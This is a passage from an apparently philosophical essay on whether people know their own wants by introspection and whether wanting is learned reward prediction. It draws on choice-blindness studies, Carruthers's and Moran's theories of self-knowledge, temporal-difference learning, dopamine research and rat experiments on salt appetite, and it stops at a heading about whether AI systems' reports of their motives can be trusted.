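Researchers disagree about how general the error is. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* calls the claim that people generally overestimate their feelings "too simple", because some studies have found underestimates and others accurate forecasts. *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting* summarises an argument by Levine and colleagues that much of the error comes from the questions researchers ask. Suppose that Ruth predicts how happy she will be about getting the flat, and a month later a researcher asks how happy she is in general. Her answer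 may be lower than her forecast because she has a cold and a difficult boss, even if she correctly predicted her feelings about the flat. *The hedonic expectancy gap* (2026) still describes the errors as robust and adds that experience does not reliably correct them, partly because people misremember their earlier forecasts as more accurate than they were.

Even large forecasting errors would not show that people are wrong about what they want now. Ruth can be right that she wants the canal flat and wrong about how much she will enjoy living in it, because wanting something is different from liking it.

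### How far to trust Ruth

People's reports of what they value are most reliable when they have just chosen between options that differ in a few features they can see and name, and paid attention while choosing. Participants in the home studies met all these conditions, and nobody has yet removed the conditions one at a time, so it is hard to say which matters most. Attention is a reasonable guess, but the researchers told everyone to pay attention, so they had no inattentive group for comparison. The evidence on how quickly such knowledge fades is mixed. In a smaller American sample, Eastwick and colleagues found that the ideals of people who stayed single did not predict whom they wanted three and a half months later, though the ideals of people who had found a partner in the meantime still predicted their feelings about that partner.

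If Ruth has just spent an evening comparing listings for flats and says that size mattered to her more than light, her friend should usually believe her, even if the friend watched and got a different impression. Her account is less reliable if something that wasn't in the listings influenced her, if she is describing the kind of flat she always likes, or if she is predicting how happy she will be living by the canal in three years.

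## From mistakes about motives to the nature of wanting

Step 2 of the exceptionalist argument is that introspection shows what kind of process wanting is. The experiments with stockings, swapped photographs and rental homes tested what people know about their choices and their reasons, so using them to assess step 2 requires a further argument.

A sceptic about introspection could argue as follows:

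1. People often name the wrong cause for a choice, and nothing in their experience warns them.
2. They go wrong because they work out a plausible answer from general beliefs about what moves people.
3. They form their ideas about what kind of state wanting is in the same way.
4. So how wanting seems to them is poor evidence of what kind of state it is.

A defender of introspection can accept that people make these errors and still argue:

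1. The cause of a want is separate from the want, and usually comes before it.
2. People can therefore miss the cause and still be aware of the want.
3. Anyone who is aware of a want in this way knows what kind of state it is.
4. So mistakes about causes do no damage to step 2.

The third premise is the weak one in both arguments. The sceptic is guessing that people form their ideas about the nature of wanting in the same way that they explain their choices, but nobody has tested this. The defender's premise is ambiguous about what it means to know what kind of state you are in. Ruth may know this in the everyday sense that she can tell she wants the flat, and does not fear it or merely believe that it is for sale. But step 2 requires her to know what a want consists of, well enough to rule out that it is a learned prediction. She could lack that knowledge even if she never mistook a want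 for a fear.

### Reading one's own mind as one reads other people's

The philosopher Peter Carruthers's theory of self-knowledge would support the sceptic's guess. People work out what others think and want using a faculty that psychologists call mindreading. Carruthers (2011) holds that people use the same faculty, and much the same evidence, to find out about their own attitudes. On this view, Ruth has some evidence that her friend lacks, such as the sentences that run through her head and her mental pictures of the kitchen, but she still has to interpret it. She does this so quickly and unconsciously that it seems to her that she simply knows. The theory is a version of introspective opacity, the thesis that people have no direct access to many of their mental states and must infer them.

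His main example comes from experiments in which students write essays against their own opinions. An experimenter might ask students who strongly oppose a rise in tuition fees to argue for one. Some sign a statement that they are taking part freely, while the experimenter leads others to think they have little choice. The two groups typically argue equally well, but afterwards only those who think they chose freely report less opposition to the rise, and some even support it. Choosing to write the essay has made them uncomfortable, and the discomfort goes away once they express a view that fits what they wrote. Other answers can also relieve it. If the experimenter first asks how important the issue is, these students say it matters little, although they rated it as important a few weeks before, and then oppose the rise as strongly as ever.

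Carruthers thinks a student in this position tries out answers in his head and gives the one that feels best. The student then hears himself say that he doesn't mind the rise, and believes he means it, much as he would believe another person who said so. If he had direct access to his real opinion, he would know he was lying, which ought to make him feel worse.

The philosopher Dominic Murphy shares Carruthers's doubts about introspection, but he questioned this example in the discussion that followed Carruthers's essay. The students may be wrong about what changed their minds but right about what they now think. Murphy accepts that people are often dramatically ignorant of the causes of their attitudes, but he does not think psychologists have clearly shown that people are wrong about the attitudes themselves.

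Carruthers replies that the students cannot have changed their minds before the question, since those who first play down the issue keep their old opinion. He adds that there is no known mechanism by which a question could replace one belief with another. The first point is good, but the second is weaker than it looks. If students settle on whichever answer feels best, that process might change their opinion as well as their answer. Strandberg and colleagues found that people's altered political answers persisted for a week, which is easier to explain if their opinions had changed too.

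Carruthers also supports the theory by arguing that people generally make mistakes about themselves when they have cues that would also mislead them about someone else, as one would expect if they use one faculty for both. Jordi Fernández objects that people don't decide what a stranger believes by checking which answer would make them feel better themselves. Carruthers answers that the feeling affects only what the student says, and that the student then interprets his own words as he would interpret someone else's.

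Georges Rey defends a modest kind of introspection. He suggests that mental states carry tags, something like the ".doc" and ".jpg" at the end of computer file names, that help people tell what state they are in. He thinks people in the experiments were paying attention to something else. He describes lying awake when an image of a quarrel with a neighbour comes to mind. The image would fit resentment, guilt, shame, or irritation with the city for not marking the boundary, yet he says it is perfectly clear to him which he feels. Carruthers replies that people can hear a friend's attitudes over the telephone, and could recognise their own in inner speech in the same way. He also objects that, on Rey's account, people stop attending to the tags whenever an experimenter looks for them, and he compares such tags to fairies at the bottom of the garden. The comparison is fair, but neither philosopher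 can cite a study of how accurate people are about thoughts like Rey's, and it is hard to see how anyone would run one.

Step 2 is doubtful whether Carruthers or Rey is right. If Carruthers is right, Ruth understands herself through a rough model of people, in which they want things and act to get them. She could use that model all her life without knowing how a brain produces a want, so her impression that wanting isn't a forecast might reflect only what the model leaves out. If Rey is right, she can detect her want more directly, by a tag, but the tag identifies the state without describing how it works. Similarly, a computer can put every ".jpg" file in the right folder without any information about how the format compresses a picture.

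### Felt urges

Carruthers makes exceptions to his theory, and they seem to include some wants. In his review of *The Opacity of Mind* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Alex Byrne points out that the title is potentially misleading, since Carruthers allows that people know without interpretation what they are seeing and imagining, as well as their "current feelings of wanting or liking". Yet in the preface, posted on the University of Maryland's *Cover Blurb* page, Carruthers lists "actively wanting" among the standard examples of thoughts that people have to interpret.

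The two statements are compatible if the feeling is only part of the want. When Ruth opens the listing, she feels a tug that she can notice without interpreting anything. But she may need to interpret it to know that she wants to live by the canal and not just to get away from her flatmates. Strong thirst needs less interpretation, because what would satisfy it is fairly obvious. So a felt urge falls under the exceptions, but a settled wish that Ruth isn't feeling at the moment does not.

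Philosophers who study feelings like the tug disagree about what they are. This is a problem for an exceptionalist who replies that people know this part of wanting directly, and that it may therefore show them something of what wanting is. In *On Valence* (2023), Carruthers considers valence, the pleasant or unpleasant side of felt desires and other emotional states. On one theory, valence is a kind of command, roughly "more of this!" or "less of this!" On the theory he prefers, it instead represents how good or bad something is for the creature. Everyone in the dispute has felt pleasure, yet they argue about which theory fits scientific findings about decisions and learning, often in animals, rather than trying to settle the question by introspecting more carefully.

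Carruthers also thinks that learning shapes the feeling. When an outcome is more pleasant than expected, an error signal raises the value the brain attaches to outcomes of that sort, and when it is less pleasant, the value falls. In *Pleasure and Desire*, he says that people experience valence as a quality that comes in degrees, not as information about value. Valence can also be unconscious, as when the gut signals to the brain that sugar or fat has arrived. If he is right, Ruth's tug could come from a learned estimate of value even though it doesn't feel like one. He may be wrong, but Ruth couldn't show that by attending to the tug, because the way it feels is consistent with his theory.

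In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2008), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people make serious mistakes even about their current experience, including when they are calm and paying attention. For example, many people think they see a wide area clearly. If they look straight ahead and slowly bring a playing card in from one side, they are surprised at how near the centre it has to be before they can identify it. Schwitzgebel also describes his wife telling him that he seems angry about doing the dishes again. He looks for the anger in good faith and finds none, but he thinks she is usually right, because she reads his face better than he reads his own mind.

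People also disagree about what emotions are like. William James tried to imagine a strong emotion without any of its bodily feelings, and reported that nothing was left. Mitchell, in *The Attitudinal Opacity of Emotional Experience*, argues that attending to an emotion mainly reveals a felt attitude towards something, rather than bodily sensations. If Mitchell is right, when Ruth attends to her longing for the flat, she may find an attraction to the flat itself as well as a flutter in her stomach. She would then learn more about her longing, but not how her brain produces the attraction.

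Schwitzgebel allows that people may judge their own experience accurately in simple cases, such as a severe pain or a patch of red in the middle of their view. A raging thirst is probably similar. But asking whether wanting is a kind of prediction is less like asking whether one is thirsty than like asking whether an emotion is anything more than bodily feelings, and people who consult their own experience give conflicting answers to that question.

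### Chater's claim that there is nothing to find

Other sceptics mostly assume that people have wants but see them badly. The psychologist Nick Chater, who has written about choice blindness with Johansson and Hall, denies that there are stable desires to see. In *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, he argues that the mind improvises an answer when someone asks a question. His main evidence is the experiment with swapped faces, in which some people explained their supposed choice by praising a woman's earrings, although the woman they had really chosen wasn't wearing any. He concludes that searching for a true self in therapy is futile and that consumer surveys are useless.

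The earrings show that people sometimes invent reasons for a preference. They may still have had a preference, since they picked a face before anyone asked them why. Davies, in *Refining our Understanding of Choice Blindness*, suggests that people who notice the swap, or whose reasons fit their original choice, may simply remember the features that mattered to them. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment, but had an interviewer help people recall in detail how they had made some of their choices. With this help, people noticed 80 per cent of the swaps, which suggests that they could remember something of how they had chosen.

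The claim about surveys is also hard to reconcile with Cash and Oppenheimer's study, in which people's stated priorities predicted their choices among new homes a day or two later. Chater has a reply in *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), where he says that people draw on their past improvisations when they produce new ones. They can therefore be quite consistent without keeping a list of preferences in their heads. This is plausible, but most people would use the word "preference" for a lasting tendency to come up with the same preference.

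If Chater is right, step 2 fails completely, because introspection can't reveal the nature of something that isn't there. But his view is also a problem for opponents of the exceptionalist who think Ruth's want is a value her brain has learned and stored, because they too are committed to something fairly stable inside her. So we can't use Chater's view to get from the failures of introspection to the conclusion that wanting is learned reward prediction.

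### Knowing a want by thinking about the flat

Byrne and the philosopher Richard Moran are more optimistic about self-knowledge. Both think people can usually find out what their own attitudes are without looking inward or studying themselves as they would a stranger.

Byrne starts with belief. If someone asks whether you believe that whales are mammals, you think about whales, not about yourself. In his Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews piece, he describes this as an inference from a fact to a belief: whales are mammals, so I believe that whales are mammals. The conclusion will be true even if the premise is false, because anyone who reasons from the premise already believes it. The inference still looks like terrible reasoning, because facts about whales are not evidence about anyone's mind.

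In *Transparency and Self-Knowledge* (2018), Byrne extends the idea to desire. Ruth sees that living in the canal flat is a desirable option and concludes that she wants to live there. This inference is less secure than the one about belief, because a depressed man may see that going to a party would be good for him and still have no wish to go. Byrne accepts such exceptions, but thinks that people generally want the options they find desirable, so the method is reliable enough to give them knowledge. The method explains why Ruth can answer immediately when her friend asks whether she wants the flat, without checking how often she has opened the listing.

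Moran puts more weight on making up one's mind. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Moran, Authority and Estrangement* (2003) quotes his view that people can know their attitudes "in a way that is not based on evidence or observation". Suppose Ruth is undecided when her friend asks whether she wants the flat. She could study herself for clues, but normally she would think about the rent, the stairs and the morning sun until she had settled the question. Her answer then has an authority that her friend's could not have, because she is deciding what to want and her friend could only predict it.

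Moran's account fits considered wants better than cravings. A smoker can decide that cigarettes aren't worth having and still want one, and Moran does not claim that deliberation determines whether people are hungry. Even a considered decision may not produce the want. Ruth could sincerely conclude that she wants to live abroad and then never look at an advertisement, in which case her friend may know better than she does what she wants. Still, his account partly explains the swapped photographs. If people came to prefer the face in their hand as they found reasons for it, they made up their minds in roughly the way he describes, but with false information about which face they had chosen.

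Byrne's and Moran's accounts do not support step 2, though an exceptionalist may welcome them as allies against Carruthers. Both explain how Ruth can know what she wants without observing the wanting. On Byrne's account, she does this by thinking about the kitchen and the canal. On Moran's, she knows her mind because she has just made it up, much as people know what they have promised because they have just promised it. On either account, we should expect her to find no prediction of reward when she asks herself what she wants, because she is thinking about the flat.

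### What a colour report leaves out

Scientists know a good deal about the mechanism behind the experience of colour. In one eye test, a person sees a yellow light of about 589 nanometres next to a mixture of red and green light. By adjusting the mixture, most people can make the two look exactly alike, although the mixture contains no 589-nanometre light.

This is possible because the eye has three kinds of colour receptor, called cones, and the rest of the visual system receives only their responses. Suppose, in made-up units, that the yellow light produces a response of 80 in the cones most sensitive to long wavelengths and 60 in those most sensitive to medium ones. (The third kind hardly responds to any of these lights.) The red light produces 50 and 10, and the green light produces 30 and 50. Together they produce 80 and 60, the same as the yellow light, so the person can't tell the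 mixture from the yellow light.

If Ruth takes this test and says that both lights look yellow, she is right about how they look. But she could report colours accurately all her life without learning from them that she has three kinds of cone, or that her visual system compares their signals. Yellow doesn't look like the result of a comparison, but she would be mistaken to conclude that it couldn't be one. It would be the same mistake to conclude that, because wanting doesn't seem like a learned prediction, it isn't one.

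The way things seem can still be useful evidence. The nineteenth-century physiologist Ewald Hering noticed that some colours look reddish-yellow or greenish-blue, but none looks reddish-green. He proposed that the visual system treats red and green as opposites, and physiologists later found cells that compare cone signals in roughly this way. So Carruthers is too harsh in *Which actions?* when he calls the methods of many philosophers of mind, including introspection, "bankrupt". The way wanting seems could suggest a theory of its mechanism or count against one. But it took other people's experiments to show that Hering was roughly right. The rival theory of three receptors was correct about the eye, even though it fitted the look of yellow less well.

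An exceptionalist might object that a light is more than how it looks, whereas a feeling is only how it feels. This may be true of feelings, but the comparison is with Ruth's experience of yellow, not the light. That experience is in her mind, just as her wanting is, and it doesn't reveal its mechanism either. Besides, wanting in the broad sense is what moves people to act, and it moved Fischman's cocaine users to press one button more than the other even when they felt no difference between them.

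Suppose Ruth knew perfectly what she wanted. In the study of rental homes, the weights she reported would match the weights behind her choices, 0.8 for size and 0.5 for light. Her brain might have learned these weights from experience, raising the weight for size a little whenever a large room turned out well. She might instead have reasoned her way to them, or been born with a liking for open space. Her report would be equally accurate in each case, so its accuracy could not show whether her wanting was learned prediction or something else. To find out, researchers would have to study how her wants form and how they change when things turn out better or worse than she expected.

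## Whether human wanting is learned reward prediction

Step 3 of the exceptionalist argument is that human wanting is not learned reward prediction. Testing this claim takes some arithmetic because "learned reward prediction" has an exact meaning in research on learning.

Suppose a mouse gets a food pellet whenever it presses a bar. Let r be the reward it gets this time, V the reward it predicted, and α a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast it learns. After each pellet, the prediction changes by this rule:

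V ← V + α(r − V)

The part in brackets is the reward prediction error. Say each pellet is worth 1, α is 0.5, and the mouse predicts nothing at first. The first error is 1, so V rises to 0.5. The second error is 0.5, and V rises to 0.75. The third is 0.25, and V rises to 0.875. The pellets are all worth the same, but the mouse learns less from each one because each is less surprising than the last.

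Psychologists had evidence that surprise matters for learning before they had much idea how the brain might register it. In *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, Dudhabhate and Costa (2026) describe Leon Kamin's discovery of "blocking" in rats. Once a rat has fully learned that one cue comes before an outcome, it learns nothing about a second cue added beside the first, even though the second also comes just before the outcome. According to the rule, this happens because the first cue has already reduced the prediction error to zero, leaving nothing to learn from.

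In the 1980s, the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the rule to events that unfold over time. In their version, called temporal-difference learning, the learner compares its prediction at one moment with its prediction at the next, as well as with any reward that arrives:

error = r + γV(next) − V(now)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. For simplicity, let γ be 1. In Herd's example, a red light comes on shortly before a mouse gets food. The mouse can't tell when the light will come on, so its prediction just beforehand is about 0. The error is therefore about V(light) at the light and 1 − V(light) at the food.

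| Pairing of light and food | V(light) at the start | Error at the light | Error at the food |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Fourth | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

With practice, the error moves from the food to the light. If the food then doesn't arrive, the error at the time it was due is about −1.

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that many dopamine neurons in macaques behave almost exactly this way. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons recorded fired more at an unexpected reward or a cue for one, did not change their firing at a fully expected reward, and fired less when an expected reward did not come. The match extends to uncertain rewards. Herd notes that when a cue leads to food only half the time, animals release about half as much dopamine at the cue and about half as much at the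 food.

Steinberg and colleagues later tested whether these signals cause learning. They used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons during a blocking experiment, and the rats learned about the second cue, which blocking normally prevents. So there is good evidence that brains learn from something like reward prediction errors. But a brain could use reward predictions to train itself even if its wants are not those predictions.

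### Wanting as the prediction or as the reward

Herd claims that human wanting is learned reward prediction. Many AI systems trained by reward have an "actor", which chooses what to do, and a "critic", which estimates how much reward is coming and uses the errors in its estimates to train the actor. Herd thinks the brain has a critic too, made up of the amygdala and related regions, and that human preferences are largely its estimates. In the extreme version of this claim, when someone says they value freedom, their concept of freedom triggers dopamine release.

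Herd acknowledges the obvious objection that a brain able to reward itself just by imagining freedom would have little reason to pursue it. He replies that the brain's critic could easily learn to distinguish a daydream from a plan that is likely to work. His evidence for abstract rewards supports a more modest claim than the one he makes. Monkeys' dopamine neurons respond when the monkeys are about to find out how much water they will get, even though finding out doesn't change the amount. Brain scans show similar responses to money and social approval.

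Herd treats Ruth's wish for the canal flat as a V, a prediction of reward, whereas Schroeder's reward theory of desire treats it as closer to r, the reward itself. On Schroeder's theory, hearing that she has got the flat would strengthen whatever she did to get it. Herd has to say what further reward her brain expects from the flat, and he would begin with rewards that evolution built in, such as food and perhaps company. Schroeder doesn't need a further reward, but he has to explain how the flat became one. Evidence that wanting is not a prediction would count against Herd's view but not Schroeder's.

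The reader who objected that he does not prefer heroin, however much it would excite his reward system, was relying on the division between critic and actor. His critic would respond strongly if he took the drug, but nothing in him plans to take it. He thinks his dislike of the idea is stored in the actor, which the critic has trained over a lifetime. Someone who studied his reward circuitry in isolation would wrongly conclude that he valued heroin.

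Herd replied that the critic rates the whole forecast, including the misery of addiction. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives a precise formula for this. The value of an outcome is its own basic reward plus the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes, weighted by their values. Suppose heroin has a basic reward of 10, addiction has a value of −100 (and not being addicted 0), and taking heroin raises the chance of addiction from 0 to 30 per cent. The value of taking it is then 10 + 0.3 × (−100), or −20. A person can be right that heroin would be very rewarding and still not want it, because what they want depends on the total.

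This answers the objection, but "learned" now has to cover much more than adjusting V after each reward. Someone who has never touched heroin learns about addiction from films and other people, and infers the rest. De Font-Reaulx's example is that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had one there. Adjusting V after each reward could not produce that preference without a world model, which is a learned picture of what leads to what. Herd accepts that the actor, the critic and the world model can interact in complicated ways, and that if the consequences don't occur to someone, the decision will rest on the high value the critic assigns to the drug.

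### Wanting more than one predicts

An addict may have the opposite problem, wanting a drug while expecting little from it. Kent Berridge has argued for decades that such cases are real and that wanting, liking and learning are separate processes in the brain. Berridge and Robinson (1998) reviewed the evidence in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* and concluded that dopamine produces neither the pleasure of a reward nor the learning about it. They proposed that it gives rewards "incentive salience", the pull that Berridge calls "wanting" in quotation marks. Berridge (2018) adds in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that this pull normally makes a considered wish more urgent.

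A prediction theorist can explain some addiction without this distinction. If a drug triggers dopamine directly, the brain may register a positive prediction error no matter how well it predicts the drug's effects. Suppose the error never falls below 0.2 and the learning rate, α, is 0.5. The brain's stored prediction, V, then rises by at least 0.1 with every dose and could end up far above anything the addict would consciously expect.

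But on that account the want should grow only as the addict takes more of the drug. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009) describes an experiment in which wanting grew without further learning. Rats learned that one cue led to a second cue, which led to sugar. The first cue gave them the most new information about what was coming, and the sugar gave them the most pleasure, but they poked their noses into the sugar dish most during the second cue. The researchers then gave some rats amphetamine just before a test, and gave some a course of heavy doses that ended a month before it. Both treatments selectively strengthened the response to the second cue among neurons in the ventral pallidum, a region that passes on reward signals. On the simple learning account, this response should have grown only after the rats found the sugar better than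 expected. The researchers had to assume that firing in this region measures wanting, so the result supports their separation of wanting from prediction and pleasure but doesn't prove it.

### The salt lever

Robinson and Berridge (2013) ran the most direct test of the simple learning rule, reported in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*. (This is Mike Robinson, not Terry Robinson, who writes with Berridge on addiction.) They trained twelve rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever always came before a squirt of water about three times as salty as the sea. Rats won't usually drink water that salty, so it went into their mouths through a tube. Another lever came before sugar water, and a third was followed by nothing. The rats learned to nibble the sugar lever and to back away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against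 the opposite wall.

After at least 50 such pairings, the experimenters injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of salt, a state the animals had never been in. The next day, they presented the levers without any liquid. The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went to it, sniffed it and gnawed it. One rat was at the slot before the lever came out. They treated the sugar lever as they always had and ignored the third, so they were not just more active in general. When the experimenters gave them the salty water later that day, the rats seemed to enjoy it, but they did not become keener on the lever. Several days later, when their salt levels were back to normal, they were much less attracted to it.

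Water this salty had always tasted disgusting to the rats. If each squirt counts as a reward of −1, the simple rule gives the lever a value V close to −1, which can't change until the rat tastes the water again. Even if salt is now worth +1, the first taste only raises V to 0 and the second to 0.5. But the rats changed how they valued the lever without tasting the water again.

Zhang and colleagues handle this with a number, κ (kappa), that stands for the current state of the body:

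wanting = r̃(r, κ) + γV(next)

Here r is the learned reward associated with the cue, and r̃ is that reward adjusted for the body's state. κ depends on that state and is always positive. It equals 1 if the body is in the same state as during learning, and rises above 1 when an appetite grows. In most cases, r̃ is κ × r. If κ is 2 for a hungry rat, a food cue with a learned reward of 0.5 attracts the rat with a strength of 1.

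Multiplying by κ fails for the salt lever because no positive multiplier can make a negative number positive. In the researchers' simulation, the value of a cue for something nasty settles at −1.3. If κ is 5, the product is −6.5, so a rat in need of salt should run away faster, and a larger κ only makes the product more negative. For these cases the researchers add instead, so r̃ is r + log κ. The natural logarithm of 5 is about 1.6, which raises the value to about 0.3 and makes the lever attractive. If κ is 2, the sum is about −0.6, so a mild shortage would leave the lever unattractive, though less so than before.

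They could have let κ be negative, but that would reverse the order of preference. If three strengths of salt water are worth −1, −2 and −3, multiplying by −1 makes the worst one the best. Adding 4 instead gives 3, 2 and 1, so the least bad is still the best, which they think is more realistic. Nobody measured κ in these rats. The formula shows what sort of change would turn avoidance into approach, but not how a rat's brain arrives at the right κ for a need it has never had.

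### Prediction with a body and a world model

A defender of reward prediction can reply that the rats did predict a reward, but by a better method than the simple rule. They had learned to associate the lever with saltiness, and the state of their bodies determined how good saltiness would be at that moment.

*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) builds bodily need into a reward-learning system by tracking how far the body is from its ideal state. Suppose the ideal salt level is 10 and a squirt of salt water adds 3. A rat at 10 ends up 3 away from the ideal, so the squirt is worth −3. A rat at 4 goes from 6 away to 3 away, so the same squirt is worth +3. *Reward Bases* (2024) also accounts for bodily need, by keeping separate learned values for different kinds of reward and weighting them by the state of the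 body. This model reproduces the rats' sudden change of behaviour, which ordinary temporal-difference learning cannot.

Recordings from dopamine neurons support the idea that reward depends on need. In *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019), the neurons' activity fell below its normal level when ordinary rats tasted salt. When rats short of salt tasted it, the activity peaked even higher than it had for sugar.

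Robinson and Berridge agree that their rats must have used a memory of what the lever led to. But they deny that the rats were making the usual kind of prediction from a world model, which relies on how good an outcome has been in the past. They also cite earlier experiments in which rats that needed salt would not work to get it until they had tasted it while in that state. Perhaps a cue can become attractive as soon as an animal enters a new state, but the animal must experience the outcome in that state before it will plan actions to get it.

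This dispute is partly about what to call a prediction. But on either side's account, the rats had learned that the lever signaled salt. They had not needed to learn that salt is good for an animal that lacks it, because evolution had supplied that. So even if their wanting was a prediction of reward, it was only partly learned.

### Wanting without noticing it

The evidence that people can want things without feeling it is weaker than the evidence from rats. The clearest case is Fischman's cocaine users, who pressed one button more than the other while calling both worthless. Berridge adds an experiment in which people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them, then could pour themselves a fruit drink. Thirsty people poured more, drank more and offered more money for the drink after happy faces than after neutral ones, and did less of all three after angry faces. Their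 ratings of their own mood did not change. The faces had no such effect on people who weren't thirsty.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Berridge, who took part in the research, describes no independent repetition of it. In several well-known experiments from the same period, cues that people didn't notice, or didn't think about, seemed to change their behaviour, but other laboratories have failed to repeat those findings. Newell and Shanks's complaint about insensitive questions may also apply, since a mood scale could miss a small change in feeling.

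Even if the result holds up, it does not show an unconscious want. The participants were thirsty and presumably knew that they wanted a drink. They missed something that made them want it a little more, just as the stocking shoppers missed the effect of position. The cocaine experiment is better evidence of an unconscious want, because its participants apparently felt no preference.

### Dopamine signals about other things

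Much of the appeal of Herd's claim comes from the match between dopamine and reward prediction errors, but recent experiments have complicated that match. *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal* (Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues, 2025) describes mice trained to go left or right for a reward depending on whether they heard mostly low or mostly high notes. In one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, dopamine followed reward in the usual way. In another part, the tail, dopamine rose when the mice turned to one side and hardly responded to reward.

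The signal in the tail shrank as the mice learned which way to turn for each sound, and grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so it did not simply register movement. It didn't change when the reward was larger or smaller than expected. Greenstreet and colleagues conclude that it carries an action prediction error, the gap between what the animal does and how strongly it was expected to do it. A turn that the mouse was 90 per cent likely to make would leave an error of 0.1, and one it was 20 per cent likely to make would leave 0.8. When the researchers artificially triggered dopamine there during a choice, the mice became more likely to make the same choice in response to that sound. In their account, the mouse finds the right response through reward learning, and this second signal turns that response into a habit.

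It is debatable whether such a habit is a want. It makes the mouse turn left, but it need not be directed at anything the mouse will get by turning. If it counts as a want on the broad definition, some wanting is not reward prediction. If it doesn't, the experiment is not evidence against Herd's claim, although it shows that dopamine can shape behaviour without carrying information about value. Herd already allows that people who act out of habit may not use the critic.

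Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, found something similar for events that required no action. They presented rats with pairs of neutral cues, A followed by B and C followed by D, without any food. Over repeated trials, dopamine responses to B and D fell further than responses to A and C in the nucleus accumbens, the target region where reward prediction errors are usually clearest. When the researchers reversed the order, so that no cue predicted B or D, the responses to B and D recovered immediately. The researchers then paired B with food. In a later test, rats looked for food during A more than during C, though food had never followed A. They had combined the link between A and B with the link between B and food, which they had learned separately.

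Dudhabhate and Costa's review, which shares an author with that experiment, calls the resemblance between dopamine signals and reward prediction errors one of the most replicated findings in neuroscience. It also concludes that the field is probably moving towards a new theory that will either greatly improve the temporal-difference account or replace it. One proposal is that dopamine signals errors in predicting all sorts of events, including rewards. That would weaken the case for identifying wants with whatever the dopamine system predicts, because a rat can predict a neutral cue without wanting it.

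### Choosing without stored values

Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, question many neuroscientists' assumption that when people choose, the brain gives each option a value on a single scale and picks the highest. Hayden and Niv argue that brains may not do this by default, though they can work out values when they need to.

Hayden and Niv use flat-hunting as an example. Ruth could compare the flats on one feature and move to another only if the first doesn't decide it, or she could take the flat that wins on the most features. Neither method produces an overall value for each flat. About half the participants in the rental-home studies went by a single feature, which fits Hayden and Niv's view better than the standard view.

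Many neurons respond more strongly to better options, but this may not mean that the brain represents values. In an early study of the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, neurons responded weakly to an option when the alternative was better and strongly to the same option when the alternative was worse. Hayden and Niv think this looks more like the result of a comparison than like a value used to make one. They suggest a stricter test of whether the response to two offers of 0.1 millilitres of juice matches the response to a single offer of 0.2. As far as they knew, nobody had run this test.

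Their alternative is that brains learn directly what to do. Suppose an actor trained by a critic chooses among four actions that give 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice. It may end up giving them strengths of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so it always takes the third. No policy gets more juice, but nobody could tell from the strengths that the fourth action is as good as the third or that the second is better than the first.

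People sometimes choose as if they had learned in this way. In an experiment by Palminteri and colleagues, participants learned which of two options was more rewarding and, separately, which of two others was less punishing. They then chose between the less rewarding option and the less punishing one. They tended to choose the less punishing one, which had been the right choice in its own pair. If they had learned what each option was worth, they would have chosen the one that sometimes gave a reward.

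Hayden and Niv argue only against the idea that the brain represents the worth of a single item on a common scale. Herd means something else by value, the expected sum of future rewards. The kind of algorithm Hayden and Niv favour can even include a critic that predicts reward. But that critic rates the situation as a whole and not each option in it, so Ruth's preference for the canal flat over the other five could be in the actor, as the heroin objector said of his own preferences. Hayden and Niv also point out that researchers infer values from preferences, so there is no independent way to check whether a neuron's activity tracks values or preferences. This makes their own view hard to test, along with any claim to have found values.

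### Versions of the identity claim

The simplest version, that wanting something is having a stored estimate built up from past rewards, is false as a general account, because the rats wanted the salt that a lever led to when all their experience of that salt had been bad. This version may still describe some wants, such as a mouse's attraction to a light that has always come before food.

A broader version does better. It says that wanting is a forecast of reward that the brain makes when needed, based on a learned picture of the world and the body's present state. This fits the salt experiment and the refusal of heroin, provided the forecast can include unlearned values. It has more trouble explaining addicts who want a drug more than they expect to benefit from it, unless the brain's forecast differs from the one they would give. It also risks fitting any choice. If Ruth gave up the canal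 flat to live near her sick father, a defender could say that her brain predicted more reward from moving. If she had stayed, the defender could have said that it predicted more reward from staying. Hayden and Niv make a similar complaint about value, which explains nothing if researchers can adjust it to match any choice. To avoid this problem, Herd would need a way to measure people's predicted reward before they choose, for things like freedom as well as food.

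There is better support for the weaker claim that reward learning shapes what people and animals want, whether or not those wants are predictions. Hayden and Niv could accept this claim, and so could the heroin objector. Schroeder's theory is also consistent with the salt experiment, since rats' dopamine neurons respond to salt as a reward when the rats need it. Schroeder would still have to show that getting the flat drives learning in Ruth's brain as getting salt does in a rat's.

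An exceptionalist who asserts step 3 is therefore right about the simplest version but has not refuted the broader one. The evidence against the simplest version also gives the exceptionalist little support, because it comes mostly from experiments on rats. If a rat's wanting already involves more than a record of past rewards, that extra complexity can't be what sets human wanting apart. Whether a language model contains any reward predictor is a separate question.

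## Whether AI systems' reports of their motives can be trusted

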